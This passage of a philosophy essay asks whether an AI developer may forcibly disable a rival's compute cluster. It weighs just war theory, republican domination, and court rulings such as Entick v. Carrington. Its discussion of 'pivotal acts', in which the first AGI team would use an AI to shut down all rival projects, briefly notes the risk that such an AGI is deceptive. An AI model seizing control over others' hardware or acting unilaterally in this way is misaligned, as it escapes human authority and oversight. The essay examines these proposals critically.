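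Reductivists usually reply that a moral permission can be real even if it would make a bad law. McMahan, for example, thinks soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally act wrongly. As Lazar explains in *The Morality and Law of War*, the law of war gives soldiers the same permissions regardless of their cause, and McMahan has defended keeping that law for practical reasons. Similarly, a reductivist could support a strict ban on private shutdowns while believing that some private shutdown would someday be morally right.

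That reply is a stronger defense of the theory than of the company. The permission depends on whether the rival's project is in fact dangerous and whether milder means would fail, and the company has only its own beliefs about both. Two developers could each sincerely believe that the other was about to cause a disaster, and each could disable the other's cluster. Steinhoff would require both to decide responsibly, but each would judge for itself whether it had done so.

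A more careful reductivist would include the chance of error in the proportionality judgment. The company would then have to discount the lives it hopes to save by the chance that the danger isn't real or that the shutdown won't work. This gives it another reason to prefer a narrow act. If the company is wrong about the danger, a harmless developer would lose a month's work under Act B, and the company could pay at least some compensation. Under Act C, the same mistake would leave every developer in the world dependent on the company until someone managed to take the ability away.

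## The view that authority comes first, however small the act

Suppose the worried company is right about its rival, has tried every milder option, and disables the rival's cluster for no longer than it has to. On the authority-first view, it may still have acted wrongly, because the decision was not its to make, and limiting the damage doesn't give it the authority to act.

### Who may veto a war

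Benbaji defends this view for war by distinguishing four groups. Actor is the small group that decides to fight and does the fighting. Political Society is the larger group in whose name Actor fights, Beneficiary is the group the war is meant to benefit, and Bearer is the group that supplies the resources and bears the risk. In a war of national defence, the last three are usually the same people, the country's citizens. In a humanitarian intervention they can differ, because a state acts in its own citizens' name to protect foreigners. Benbaji argues that Political Society, Beneficiary and Bearer may all veto the war.

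Benbaji relies on Raz's test for Beneficiary and Bearer. Under this test, someone has authority over you if you would do better by obeying them than by trusting your own judgment. In Benbaji's example, two siblings hire an arbitrator to divide their late mother's estate. Both know they are biased, so they are more likely to reach a fair division by accepting the ruling than by arguing. But they have to treat the ruling as final. Reopening the question would defeat the purpose of hiring an arbitrator, and merely adding the ruling to their other reasons would count the same considerations twice, because the arbitrator has already weighed them.

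To apply the test to war, Benbaji makes three factual assumptions:

- Leaders can gain fame and power from an unjust war at little personal risk, which distorts their judgment.
- The people a war is meant to benefit know better than their leaders how much that benefit is worth to them.
- The people who will pay for a war prefer any acceptable peaceful alternative.

If he is right, a veto by Beneficiary suggests that the cause is not good enough, and a veto by Bearer suggests that the war is unnecessary. He thinks people's judgments about their own interests are a better guide to justice than their leaders' direct judgments, though he doesn't claim that the public is good at judging whether wars are just.

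For Act B, the 30-day shutdown of one rival cluster, the Beneficiary is everyone the rival's AI might kill, which could be all of humanity. The Bearers are those who supply the means and run the risk on the company's side, mainly its shareholders and staff. If the rival is abroad and its government might retaliate, citizens of the company's country are Bearers too. The rival is not a Bearer, because the term covers only burdens on the side that acts. A hospital that rents time on the disabled cluster may suffer most, but it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

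Making the act narrower reduces the number of Bearers, perhaps to a few shareholders who would profit from the rival's lost month. The number of Beneficiaries stays the same, because the company claims to act for everyone on Earth whether the cluster is off for a day or forever. A narrow act also weakens one of Benbaji's safeguards. Bearers object to unnecessary wars because wars burden them heavily, but they have little reason to object to a shutdown that hardly affects them.

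It is hard to see how humanity could veto anything. Benbaji cites the standard that humanitarian intervention requires either a request from the intended beneficiaries or compelling evidence that they would welcome it. Polls showing that people fear advanced AI would not establish that they would welcome a company's intervention, because someone can fear advanced AI and still not want one developer to break into another's data centre.

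### The argument from fair participation

Benbaji gives a different argument for why Political Society, the people in whose name Actor fights, has a veto. Two parties, the Greens and the Capitalists, disagree about how to spend some resources for the benefit of future generations. If they can't agree, the resources disappear and each party scores 0. If one wins, it scores 10 and the other scores −2. A fair procedure that gives each an even chance is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 to each party, so both should accept it in advance.

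The loser ends up worse off than if nobody had decided, so Raz's test can't explain why it should comply. Benbaji argues that the loser should comply because both sides accepted a fair procedure they expected to benefit from. The procedure would be useless if the loser could ignore any result it thought was wrong.

A company that halts its rival's project takes the winner's share without going through any procedure, even if the halt lasts only 30 days. But a company that fears extinction would value losing at much less than −2. If it valued losing at −1,000, an even chance of winning would be worth −495, far below the 0 it would get from a stalemate. A stalemate isn't really available, though, because a project that nobody halts goes ahead. An even chance is still better than certain defeat, so the company has good reason to want a public procedure, but the argument gives it less reason to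 obey the result if it loses.

Benbaji's requirement also has limits, and a company could try to use each of them:

- People who fight only for themselves, with their own means and at their own risk, need nobody's permission.
- Even a mafia that could never represent a people may protect the victims of a genocidal state, as any private person may.
- A veto does not bind if it is clearly mistaken, or if the people who issue it are radically uninformed.

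The exception for defending others looks the most promising for Act B. It applies only if the company isn't acting in the public's name and has no duty to. Benbaji doesn't say in general when someone has that duty, but he does discuss armed volunteers who patrol the US border. If border control ought to be done in the public's name, and only the state can authorise it, the volunteers lack authority no matter how many Americans support them. Deciding which AI projects may run seems closer to border control than to rescuing someone under attack, at least until an attack is imminent.

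The exception for clear mistakes is less useful. Benbaji, following Raz, counts a mistake as clear if someone can recognise it without going back through all the underlying reasons. A company would usually have to go back through those reasons to show that a regulator is wrong about a model.

Benbaji allows that an unauthorised war may be just. In one of his cases, a general sees an imminent attack that the politicians have missed, strikes first without orders and saves thousands of lives. Benbaji thinks the war may be just even though the general was wrong to start it, because the chain of command is how his society settles such disagreements. Similarly, a reckless developer might have no grounds to complain about being stopped, but the public could still have grounds to complain about who stopped it.

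### Right, strong and still not entitled

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein defends a Kantian version of the view, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment being reliable. He asks what is wrong with war apart from the death and destruction, which earthquakes also cause. His answer, which he takes from Kant and explains in the University of Toronto's *'Completely misunderstood'*, is that force decides everything in war, and which side wins does not depend on which side is right. Many people in medieval Europe disagreed, because they took victory as a sign of God's approval.

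McMahan, in *The Battle of the Lexicons*, quotes Ripstein as inferring from this that aggressive war is always wrong because it creates the condition in which force decides. In Ripstein's view, defensive war isn't even presumptively wrong, because the defender is only resisting that condition. The alternative to that condition is the state. The University of Toronto's summary of Ripstein's book *Kant and the Law of War* describes the state as a public legal order that brings all uses of force under law. Thibault quotes Ripstein as writing that being right and strong "does not give you the right of the stronger".

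Ripstein is writing about states, but much the same applies to Act B. Two companies disagree about whether a project is dangerous, and one of them wins because its engineers can get into the other's cluster. With worse engineers it would have lost, even if its evidence had been better. Switching the cluster off for a month instead of a year doesn't make the outcome depend any more on who is right.

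Suppose a man says his neighbour owes him twenty pounds, and she denies it. Even if he is right, he can't take the money from her purse, because he would be making himself the judge of a dispute between equals. Taking only five pounds would wrong her less, but in the same way.

If the rival is in another country, the company may also override that country's law. Ripstein thinks each nation has a right not to have its legal system subordinated to another's. A company is not a nation, but if it disables a cluster that local law allows, it replaces that law with its own judgment for as long as the cluster is off.

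The company could reply that the rival used force first. A reckless developer exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to, so Act B might count as resistance. This is a good reply if the danger is beyond serious dispute. Otherwise, the company can call its act defensive only by assuming it is right about the danger, and a Kantian wants a public judge to settle that kind of dispute.

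Even without that reply, the Kantian argument may prove less than its supporters want. It shows that Act B wrongs the rival, but not that nobody may ever commit a small wrong to prevent an enormous one. That claim needs a further argument, since many people would take the five pounds if it would save a life.

### Who should hold the means to halt AI

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts narrow means but does not want AI developers to control them. He was responding to the view that the first team to build a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human abilities across the board) should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held this view.

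Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet. His example is a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he rejects the idea that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such devices.

He rejects it even though he says targeting hardware is much nicer than using explosives or brainwashing campaigns. He thinks this is the main reason well-meaning people are drawn to both ideas. But a gentle act can still be forcible by his definition, which covers anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. He includes tiny robots that destroy chips without directly harming anyone. Act B would also count, since it involves getting into the rival's computers.

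Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI, although he would say that "the world", not the leading team, allows them to continue. He denies that the leading team must therefore stop the other projects itself. Long before the team has an AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

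His objections to Idea B are mostly about consequences. Invading other people's property to destroy their hardware is dangerous and frightening, and using an AGI to do it adds the risk that the AGI is deceptive. He also thinks merely intending to do it makes rivals more fearful and more likely to race.

Critch's grounds are weaker than Ripstein's because they depend on predictions. If a company could carry out Act B by ordinary hacking, without an AGI and without alarming anyone, much of his case would no longer apply. He originally wrote of "legitimate" global regulation, which sounded more like a claim about authority. A commenter objected that the word blurred separate complaints. Someone who develops a COVID test might be told that it doesn't work, that the regulator hasn't approved it, or that the boss won't allow it, and calling the test illegitimate makes these sound like one problem.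 Critch agreed and replaced the phrase with one about "a broader base of consensual actors". His view therefore seems to rest on consent as well as consequences, but he doesn't say whose consent would be enough.

### Force that people can predict and avoid

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives another reason to care who uses force. He wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yudkowsky thinks building superintelligence would kill everyone, and he wants an international ban. But he insists that lawful force is very different from unlawful force, even when both do the same physical harm.

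In a well-run state, he argues, people can predict the state's violence and avoid it. Someone who pays her taxes knows that the state won't use force against her for not paying. The force also comes from a few known sources, such as the national and city governments, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. Predictability helps even when a law is unjust, because people can at least stay out of trouble by obeying it.

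Yudkowsky would apply this to AI through a treaty that put the specialised chips for large AI models in a limited number of supervised data centres. If a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, the signatories would give it a clear warning and then destroy its data centre with conventional weapons. He is therefore willing to support an airstrike that could kill people if it enforces a known rule. On his test, Act B would be unlawful even though it injures nobody. The graduated view, on which a milder act needs less authority, does not easily explain why the airstrike would be allowed and Act B would not.

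Yudkowsky also argues that partial halts achieve little, so he has a practical reason to oppose unlawful force as well.

A company could meet part of his standard by publishing a list of forbidden experiments, saying exactly how it would respond to each, and giving every developer a chance to comply. Act B would then be fairly predictable and avoidable. But the number of companies setting rules matters at least as much as the clarity of the rules. If one company may do this, so may any other, and a developer might have to obey twenty different lists from companies that want it to fail.

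Predictability doesn't always favour states, either. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that, in the English Civil War, Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament kept to rules that the king was breaking. Another, who lives in Russia, described laws so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets the authorities punish whomever they like. These examples suggest that a state can lose its claim to obedience, but not that a company gains one by being careful.

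### If public bodies refuse to act

The most serious objection to the authority-first view came from the comments on both essays. One commenter on Critch's post wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter argued that people who consider pivotal acts usually imagine a world much like the present one, in which they are worried about AI and most institutions aren't. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade it to act. The commenter accepted that unilateral action had the drawbacks Critch described, but thought its supporters were more pessimistic than Critch about convincing anyone.

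In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet with a network of pulse devices that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If a single institution imposed the system on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. He would prefer that several states and companies each do part of the work, such as designing the devices or installing them in different jurisdictions. He doesn't predict that this approach will succeed, but he thinks it is safer and more practical because the change would happen piece by piece.

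In the first comment under the follow-up, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how those operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. He said he talks about burning all GPUs because a vague plan can sound harmless, and he wants nobody to miss how frightening such plans are.

Dividing up the work, as Critch's plan does, also doesn't create authority. Ten companies that each lack the right to disable a cluster still lack it when they act together. But if each government installs devices in its own territory under its own law, every part of the system has some authority. Critch's process therefore answers the objection only if each participant stays within its existing powers, which leaves out any country that refuses to take part.

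On Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter asked what should happen "when the Law refuses to act", given how much money large technology companies can spend on influencing politics. One reply was that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, humanity then goes extinct, hopefully with some dignity. Another was that private violence would fail because the American and Chinese militaries would protect AI projects they considered important, and fighting them would be harder than winning the argument over legislation. This second reply is persuasive about open violence, but less persuasive about a company that can quietly switch off a cluster.

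Some people think authority can pass to whoever is able to act. Benbaji discusses David Luban's view that the United States had the authority to intervene in Kosovo on behalf of the international community, because its military dominance had led others to expect it to lead and they were unlikely to act without it. A leading AI company could make a similar claim. But critics of American interventions reply that a country that intervenes only where its own interests are at stake can't speak for the world, even when an intervention does some good. A company that halted only its competitors would be open to the same criticism.

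The company's case for acting also depends on why the public body hasn't acted. If a regulator has examined the evidence and decided to let the project continue, a company that halts it is overruling the regulator. The company has a better case if no regulator has the power to halt the project, because then there is no decision to overrule. Perez's survey suggests that this is common, since few laws yet provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. Even then, the company could first ask a court for an order or the government for an emergency law.

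A company could also prepare for officials to change their minds. Another commenter on Critch's post argued that a shock such as COVID-19 doesn't make politicians smarter but can change their priorities. Someone who already had vaccine factories and trial designs ready would have found it much easier to get quick approval. A company that knows how to shut down a cluster safely could similarly offer its plan to a government. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, however, worried that states regulate dangerous technologies only after a clear demonstration of the danger, which could be too late with superintelligence.

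The authority-first view can allow a company to act in some emergencies. If a rival's system were already attacking a hospital and nobody had time to call the police, Benbaji's exception for the defence of others would apply, and a Kantian could treat the halt as resistance to force. The law could recognise the company's right to act and let a court review the decision afterwards. The right would still cover only what was needed to stop the attack.

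The view is much harder to defend in a slow emergency. Suppose a company has good evidence that a project will kill millions of people within a year. It shows the evidence to every responsible government, and they all decline to act. Unless their mistake is obvious, the view implies that the company should keep trying to persuade them and leave the cluster running. If the company is right, millions die because it respected a wrong decision. Defenders can answer that the same rule restrains every company that is equally sure but mistaken, though this doesn't prevent those deaths.

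### Whether an owner may refuse to supply

On this view, the company may not carry out Act B outside an emergency. It may not disable the cluster, even for an hour, unless it has a court order, a power given to it by a public body, or the rival's agreement. Once it has one of these, restraint matters again, since a judge who approved the shutdown would probably want to know why a shorter one wouldn't do.

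Act A, the refusal to supply or serve, is a harder case. A refusal by Nvidia could do more damage than Act B, yet none of the arguments for the authority-first view clearly rules it out. Nvidia would be using its own means, so it would have little need to ask Bearers outside the company. It would take nothing that belongs to the developer, and its refusal would not meet Critch's definition of force or be the kind of violence Yudkowsky wants to reserve for the state.

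Defenders of this view would say that permitting the more harmful act and forbidding the milder one is not arbitrary, because authority depends on whose decision it is. Nvidia decides whom it sells to, within the limits of contract and competition law, while the developer and its government decide whether a cluster the developer already owns may run.

This answer works well for an ordinary supplier that the developer can replace, but less well for a dominant one. Suppose Nvidia refused to sell to anyone who didn't let it inspect their research and approve each new model. It would be withholding only its own chips, but it would also be setting rules for an entire industry, much as a regulator does. Benbaji's requirement covers fights that ought to be fought in the public's name, whether or not the people fighting claim to act in it. By analogy, a supplier that governs developers through its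 sales terms might need public approval even though each refusal is lawful, while a supplier that once refused a single reckless customer would not.

Act C, the lasting ability to disable any cluster anywhere, is the easiest to reject if the company builds it secretly and answers to nobody. Critch's Idea A allows humanity to have powerful means of shutting down hardware, so he doesn't object to such means existing. A public body might hold them under law, with rules that developers knew in advance. A company might also hold a more limited version, covering only its customers' own machines, if those customers freely agreed to it when they bought their chips.

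## The view that a narrow act rests on a broad power

Suppose the company carries out Act B, the 30-day shutdown of one rival cluster. After the rival gets its machines back, every developer still knows that the company can turn off a competitor's computers. On the hidden-power view, this ability is what needs authority, and describing the act as narrow draws attention away from it.

### The doorkeeper

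The view builds on an account of freedom by the political philosopher Philip Pettit. Isaiah Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors, including doors the person doesn't want to go through. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, people get through only because he lets them. Pettit calls this standby control and thinks it makes them unfree.

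Pettit calls this relationship domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it could interfere with the other's choices at its own discretion, by which he means "with little or no difficulty or danger". Good intentions don't remove the domination. An employee whose boss may fire him at will depends on the boss's goodwill, even if the boss would rather not have the power.

A company that could disable any cluster would control who could develop AI. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The head of a small AI developer could hardly do so while arguing with the company over a patent, because she would know it could turn off her computers if the talks went badly.

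One shutdown might be enough to make other developers defer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a worker whose boss has never threatened him. He does what he's told because he has seen the boss fire other people.

Courts sometimes judge a power before anyone has used it on the person who complains. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co. (1988)*, an Ohio city required a licence for newspaper vending machines on public property. The mayor could refuse one, or attach whatever terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The newspaper challenged the rule without applying for a licence, and the US Supreme Court allowed the challenge because unlimited discretion over permits can frighten people into censoring themselves even if the official never abuses it. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the European Court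 of Human Rights held that the mere existence of Russia's secret surveillance law interfered with a man's rights, although he couldn't show that anyone had spied on him. Both cases concern public bodies, so they don't directly govern a company, but both courts treated an unused power as a harm in itself.

Two instances of Act B could look identical from outside but rest on different amounts of power, depending on how the company carried out the shutdown. It might have used a password that one of the rival's employees left in a public file, in which case it loses the ability once the rival changes the password. Or it might have used a secret flaw in most of the world's AI chips, in which case it still has something close to Act C, the lasting ability to disable any cluster anywhere.

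Pettit distinguishes a mugger's brief opportunity from power that rests on a lasting advantage, but he counts both as domination. Dorothea Gädeke, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks the mugger dominates nobody unless his power rests on a social hierarchy. On her account, even the company with the secret flaw may not dominate its rivals unless law or custom ranks it above them.

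The view can also apply to Act A, the refusal to supply or serve. In his early work, the political theorist Frank Lovett argued that domination depends partly on how hard it is to leave. A worker who could easily find an equally good job has little to fear from his boss, but a developer with no other source of chips has to stay on good terms with Nvidia even if Nvidia never refuses anyone.

### Two descriptions of one act

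The company will say that it disabled one cluster for 30 days, while its critics will say that it enforced a rule about who may train AI. Both descriptions can be true, but every step of the proportionality test gives a different result depending on which one is used.

| Step | "Disabled one cluster for 30 days" | "Enforced a rule about who may train AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Needs a legal power to turn off this cluster, which a court order might supply | Needs a legal power to regulate developers, which normally comes from a legislature |
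| Legitimate aim | Stopping one dangerous project | Controlling who develops AI, which a competitor may want for commercial reasons |
| Suitability | Passes if the cluster stays off and the delay reduces the danger | Passes if developers obey the rule and don't move their training somewhere hidden |
| Necessity | Alternatives include a warning or a ten-day shutdown | Alternatives include an industry standard or public licensing |
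| Balance | Costs the rival a month's work and may harm the cluster's customers | Adds the projects that other developers give up out of fear |

The broad description can sometimes help the company's case. If one shutdown frightens ten other developers into taking more care, that is a benefit the narrow description leaves out. But the company has to use the same description for benefits and harms, so it can't fairly count the ten developers' improved safety and then treat one developer's lost month as the only harm.

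A stated policy is the clearest evidence for the broad description. If the company has announced that it will shut down anyone who trains a very large model without safety tests, Act B enforces that rule. Publishing its rules would make the company's use of force more predictable, as Yudkowsky wants, but would also make the company look more like a regulator.

If the company has no stated policy, its preparations may show what it was doing. A tool that works on one cluster fits the narrow description, but a tool that works on most clusters, along with a list of their locations, suggests something broader.

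Readiness to repeat the act is by itself weaker evidence of a broad power, since anyone who acts for a reason would probably do the same again in similar circumstances. A customer who unplugs a restaurant's sparking fryer would presumably unplug the next one too, but she isn't regulating restaurants, and their owners don't have to plan around her. The broad description fits much better if other developers change their plans because of what the company might do, and the company knows this and keeps the tool.

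The International Court of Justice (2003) faced a similar problem in the *Oil Platforms* case. American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in October 1987 and April 1988, and the United States claimed self-defence both times. The court rejected the claim. It thought the 1987 attack might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. But the 1988 attacks were part of a larger operation called Praying Mantis, and the court considered that whole operation when it judged whether they were proportionate. A company that had planned a series of shutdowns could likewise expect a court to consider the whole series, even if the company asked it to look only at the first.

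The court also noted that American forces had attacked one platform in 1987 as a "target of opportunity", without having identified it earlier as a suitable military target. This counted against the claim that the attack was necessary. Too little planning could therefore make the company's shutdown look unnecessary, while too much could make it look like the enforcement of a policy.

### The effects of preparing

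A power can do harm while its owner is still building it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch expects that an organisation planning a forcible pivotal act would have to hire people who could at least tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They would find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which would stop wanting to work with them. As the team grew and changed, its members would come to distrust one another too. A new hire with fairly ordinary opinions might look like someone who would betray the plan.

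Staff who left would carry the news to rivals. Critch thinks fear drives rivals to race, and that fear would extend to their own safety, because a raid on the machines could go wrong and hurt people. If the team got the technology, it would also feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves.

Critch writes about plans to stop every other project, and a company that prepared only for Act B might cause less alarm. But its rivals would have to take its word for that limit, since a tool for disabling one cluster may look much like a tool for disabling many. Someone who is sure that a rival's AI would kill everyone could accept all these harms and still think the preparation worthwhile. But a company that counts only the harms during the 30 days leaves out those that begin long before.

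Other critics object that the idea treats a political problem as a technical one. The LessWrong post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) argues that, since the leading developers apparently don't intend a pivotal act, people's safety will depend on regulation. In the discussion that followed, one critic pointed out that a ban on building AGI restricts people's freedom. Either a majority agrees to the ban and enforces it, or a minority forces it on everyone, and the critic thought "pivotal act" was a nicer name for the second. The critic also doubted that anyone with so much power would stop after one limited act.

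Another participant replied that this misunderstood the concept, because people who discuss pivotal acts want a concrete, minimal plan so that nobody has to let an AI do whatever it thinks best. That is a fair correction about the AI, but it doesn't address the critic's worry about what the people in charge of it would be able to do, since a minimal plan limits only what they intend.

### Dangerous abilities that trouble nobody

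According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common objection to Pettit's approach is that no one could escape domination if every ability to interfere counted as domination. A strong man could beat up most of his neighbours, for example, and a carer could throw a patient down the stairs. The encyclopedia also gives a reply, which is that domination depends on what people can do without risking a penalty. Because the law punishes assault, the neighbours can mostly ignore the man's strength.

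The company could claim to be like the strong man, since the law punishes break-ins too and its engineers' skill therefore need not frighten anyone. This is a good defence for a company that obeys the law, but a poor one for a company that wants to carry out Act B. If it expects the rival's AI to kill millions of people, it may consider a prison sentence for its chief executive acceptable, and in that case the law will not deter it. If it argues that society should excuse Act B because the act is so narrow, it is asking to be exempt from the penalty that made its engineers' skill tolerable.

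The company might also say that careful developers have nothing to fear. The political theorist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but, as everyone knows, attacks only the black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. By analogy, a company that shut down only reckless projects might dominate only reckless developers. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the white children know they aren't targets, whereas a developer can't be so sure, since the company decides what counts as reckless and may change its mind.

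The best reply may be that the rival's project itself threatens everyone's freedom. If it succeeds, the rival could control a system powerful enough to overrule everyone else, with no outside check on its use. Stopping the project might then leave people less exposed to unchecked power. But a company building a similar system can't easily use this argument, because stopping the rival might only change who ends up with the power.

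It also might not help if both companies could disable each other's clusters. Andreas Schmidt compares this balance to two equally skilled gunslingers, who are still at each other's mercy. Other philosophers deny that this is domination, because neither gunslinger has a higher status, but companies would still find it unpleasant to operate this way.

### Whether a company can bind itself

The company might keep its ability to shut down the project but restrict how it can be used. For example, it could design a shutdown command that works only with digital signatures from any three of five keyholders. If each command specified a cluster and a time period, nobody could reuse the signatures for a different shutdown. The company could also give the shutdown tool an expiry date, or promise not to use it without an outside body's consent.

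According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and Lovett both deny that the powerful reduce domination by regulating themselves. The doorkeeper who promises to keep the doors open can still break his promise. For domination to be reduced, Pettit requires either an outside check or an inner obstacle strong enough to disable the person, such as a deep-seated neurosis.

By this standard, the choice of keyholders matters a great deal. Five executives whom the chief executive can replace would restrain the company little more than a promise would, and a review board of its own staff would raise similar doubts. Independent keyholders would be a real check. Giving the rival a veto would protect it completely, but would also let a reckless rival refuse every shutdown.

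An expiry date could bind the company without anyone else's help. If the tool stops working on, say, 31 December and the company cannot extend it, the company has disabled itself in roughly Pettit's sense. Until that date, though, its power is unchecked, and engineers who have built one such tool may be able to build another. If the company can renew the tool whenever it likes, the expiry date binds it no more than a promise would.

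Neither device gives the company authority to carry out the shutdown. Suppose three respected scientists hold the keys and approve Act B. They may have protected the rival from a rash decision, but they have no more right to turn off its cluster than the company does. If the keyholder is a judge acting under a statute, she can both restrain the company and give it the outside authority it lacked. The company is then carrying out a public decision.

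In his earlier work, Lovett was more hopeful about written rules. He imagined a dominant group that agrees to have its privileges written down and enforced by independent judges. He thought this would reduce domination even though the rules still favoured the group, because its members could no longer act on a whim. A company could similarly publish a charter for shutdowns and let developers sue if it broke the charter. But one group can write the rules for everyone else, as white governments did under apartheid. A charter that the company wrote alone would have a similar defect, though developers would probably still prefer it to no charter.

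The charter would also need courts to enforce it, so even a company that binds itself depends on an outside authority. That authority restrains the company but doesn't empower it to act. In *Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights gave weight to such remedies, reasoning that widespread suspicion of abuse is harder to justify where people can effectively challenge a secret power.

Handing the ability to a public body doesn't remove the danger either. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post doubted that anyone could design an enforcement system strong enough to prevent dangerous AI indefinitely but useless for stifling dissidents. Pettit accepts the general worry, since a state that can protect people from one another can also dominate them. He answers that citizens must share control over the state through elections, the courts, the media and protest. People who lose under such a system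 have reason to attribute the decision to tough luck rather than a hostile will. A developer might be able to see a regulator's shutdown order that way, but would find it much harder if the order came from a competitor, even with three independent signatures on it.

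## Whether courts let modest means make up for a missing legal power

If the company ended up in court over Act B, its lawyers would probably stress that it had disabled only one cluster, for 30 days, and hurt nobody. Officials have made similar arguments for centuries, sometimes when it was doubtful that the law let them act at all. Their cases are the best evidence of whether courts accept restraint as a substitute for authority.

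### Aiming at one website and blocking others

The European Court of Human Rights first asks whether a government's act was lawful. If it was not, the Court need not look for milder means or weigh the harms.

*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) began in June 2009, when a criminal court in Denizli ordered the blocking of a single website whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The site was on Google Sites, which hosts many people's pages. The telecommunications directorate said that the only way to block it was to block all of Google Sites, and the next day the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, who had no connection with the offending site, could no longer reach the pages where he published his academic work. He asked the court to block only the offending address, and it refused. In April 2012 he told the European Court that he was still cut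 off, although as far as he knew the case against the other site's owner had ended a year earlier.

Turkish law let judges block a publication if they had grounds to suspect that its content amounted to certain crimes. But nobody suspected this of Yıldırım's site or Google Sites, and nothing in the law authorised blocking an entire domain. The Court therefore ruled against Turkey on legality and saw no need to examine the other requirements. It accepted that the measure was not, strictly speaking, a wholesale ban, but said that its limited effects did not make it less significant.

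*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) is similar. In December 2012 Russia's drug-control service decided to block *The Rastaman Tales*, a website of folk stories about cannabis. The telecoms regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked the site's IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. Many other sites shared that address, including Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing. The Russian government defended the block partly by arguing that it was modest, because Roskomnadzor had warned the hosting company and waited five days, the block had lasted no more than three months, and Kharitonov could have published elsewhere in the meantime. The Court again decided the case on legality and did not rule on whether the block was necessary.

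The Court objected mainly to how much latitude Russian law gave Roskomnadzor. The regulator did not have to check who else used an address before blocking it, although a common online tool would have shown this. A Slovak research group, the European Information Society Institute, told the Court that Russia had blocked about 6.5 million online resources by June 2017, 97 per cent of them only as a side effect of blocking something else.

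Three of the seven judges agreed that Russia had broken the law but disagreed with their colleagues about who was at fault. They thought the statute was precise enough but Roskomnadzor had gone beyond it, so the block had no basis in Russian law. Act B would fail on this simpler ground in any country where no law lets one company disable another's computers. The Court decided *Kharitonov* along with three other cases, and Inforrm's *Four Russian cases on internet blocking* (2020) reports that Russia lost all four. In one, the authorities had blocked a whole website because of a single page or file.

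The Court valued restraint, but wanted the law itself to require it. In *Yıldırım* it criticised the Turkish judges for not checking whether a narrower block was possible, and blamed the statute, which did not require them to check. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who agreed with the result, listed eleven things a blocking law should contain, including a limit on how long a block lasts, notice to the people affected and a right of appeal. A company could voluntarily set a 30-day limit and promise to notify its rival, but it could just as easily drop both commitments.

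The Court's judgments bind states. Under a 2016 Council of Europe recommendation, which the Court quotes in *Kharitonov*, the same conditions should apply when "private-sector actors" block a platform, but the recommendation is addressed to governments and binds no company. The judgments establish that legality comes before necessity, but they are a poor test of a careful measure because both blocks affected far more than their target, much as the government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone.

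### Officials who did as little damage as they could

*Entick v. Carrington*, which the Court of Common Pleas decided in 1765, is a better test. In November 1762 the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state, suspected John Entick of writing for *The Monitor*, a paper hostile to the government. He ordered four royal messengers to arrest Entick and seize his books and papers. They entered through an open outer door at eleven in the morning, searched for four hours and took some of his papers. When Entick sued for trespass, the messengers pleaded that they had done "as little damage to the plaintiff as they possibly could".

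The defendants lost anyway. Lord Camden, the chief justice, said that every invasion of private property is a trespass, however minute, and that even someone who only bruises the grass has to justify himself. The justification must come from a statute or from the principles of the common law. If the law books contain none, the owner wins. Private necessity is one such justification, and it lets a sailor tie up at a stranger's dock in a storm. Camden's rule therefore lets people act uninvited in some cases, but not merely because the intrusion is small.

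Camden also considered whether courts could allow searches like this one but add safeguards, such as proof beforehand, a witness, and an inventory of whatever the messengers took. He rejected the idea, saying that judges who "mould an unlawful power into a convenient authority, by new restrictions" would be legislating. Of all the reasoning in these cases, this comes closest to the company's situation, because the company would be asking a court to accept a power that nobody had given it on the ground that it had used the power carefully.

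The messengers' lawyers also argued that the government needed this power to keep order. Camden answered that the common law "does not understand that kind of reasoning". He said that if Parliament thought the power necessary, it could revive the old law requiring printers to have a licence.

Supporters of the hidden-power view can cite how Camden assessed the warrant. He considered everything it allowed, which was the seizure of all Entick's papers, and not only what the messengers had done with it. Supporters of the graduated view can cite his remark that the law behind a power should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". A small power might then rest on a vaguer law, but it would still need some law.

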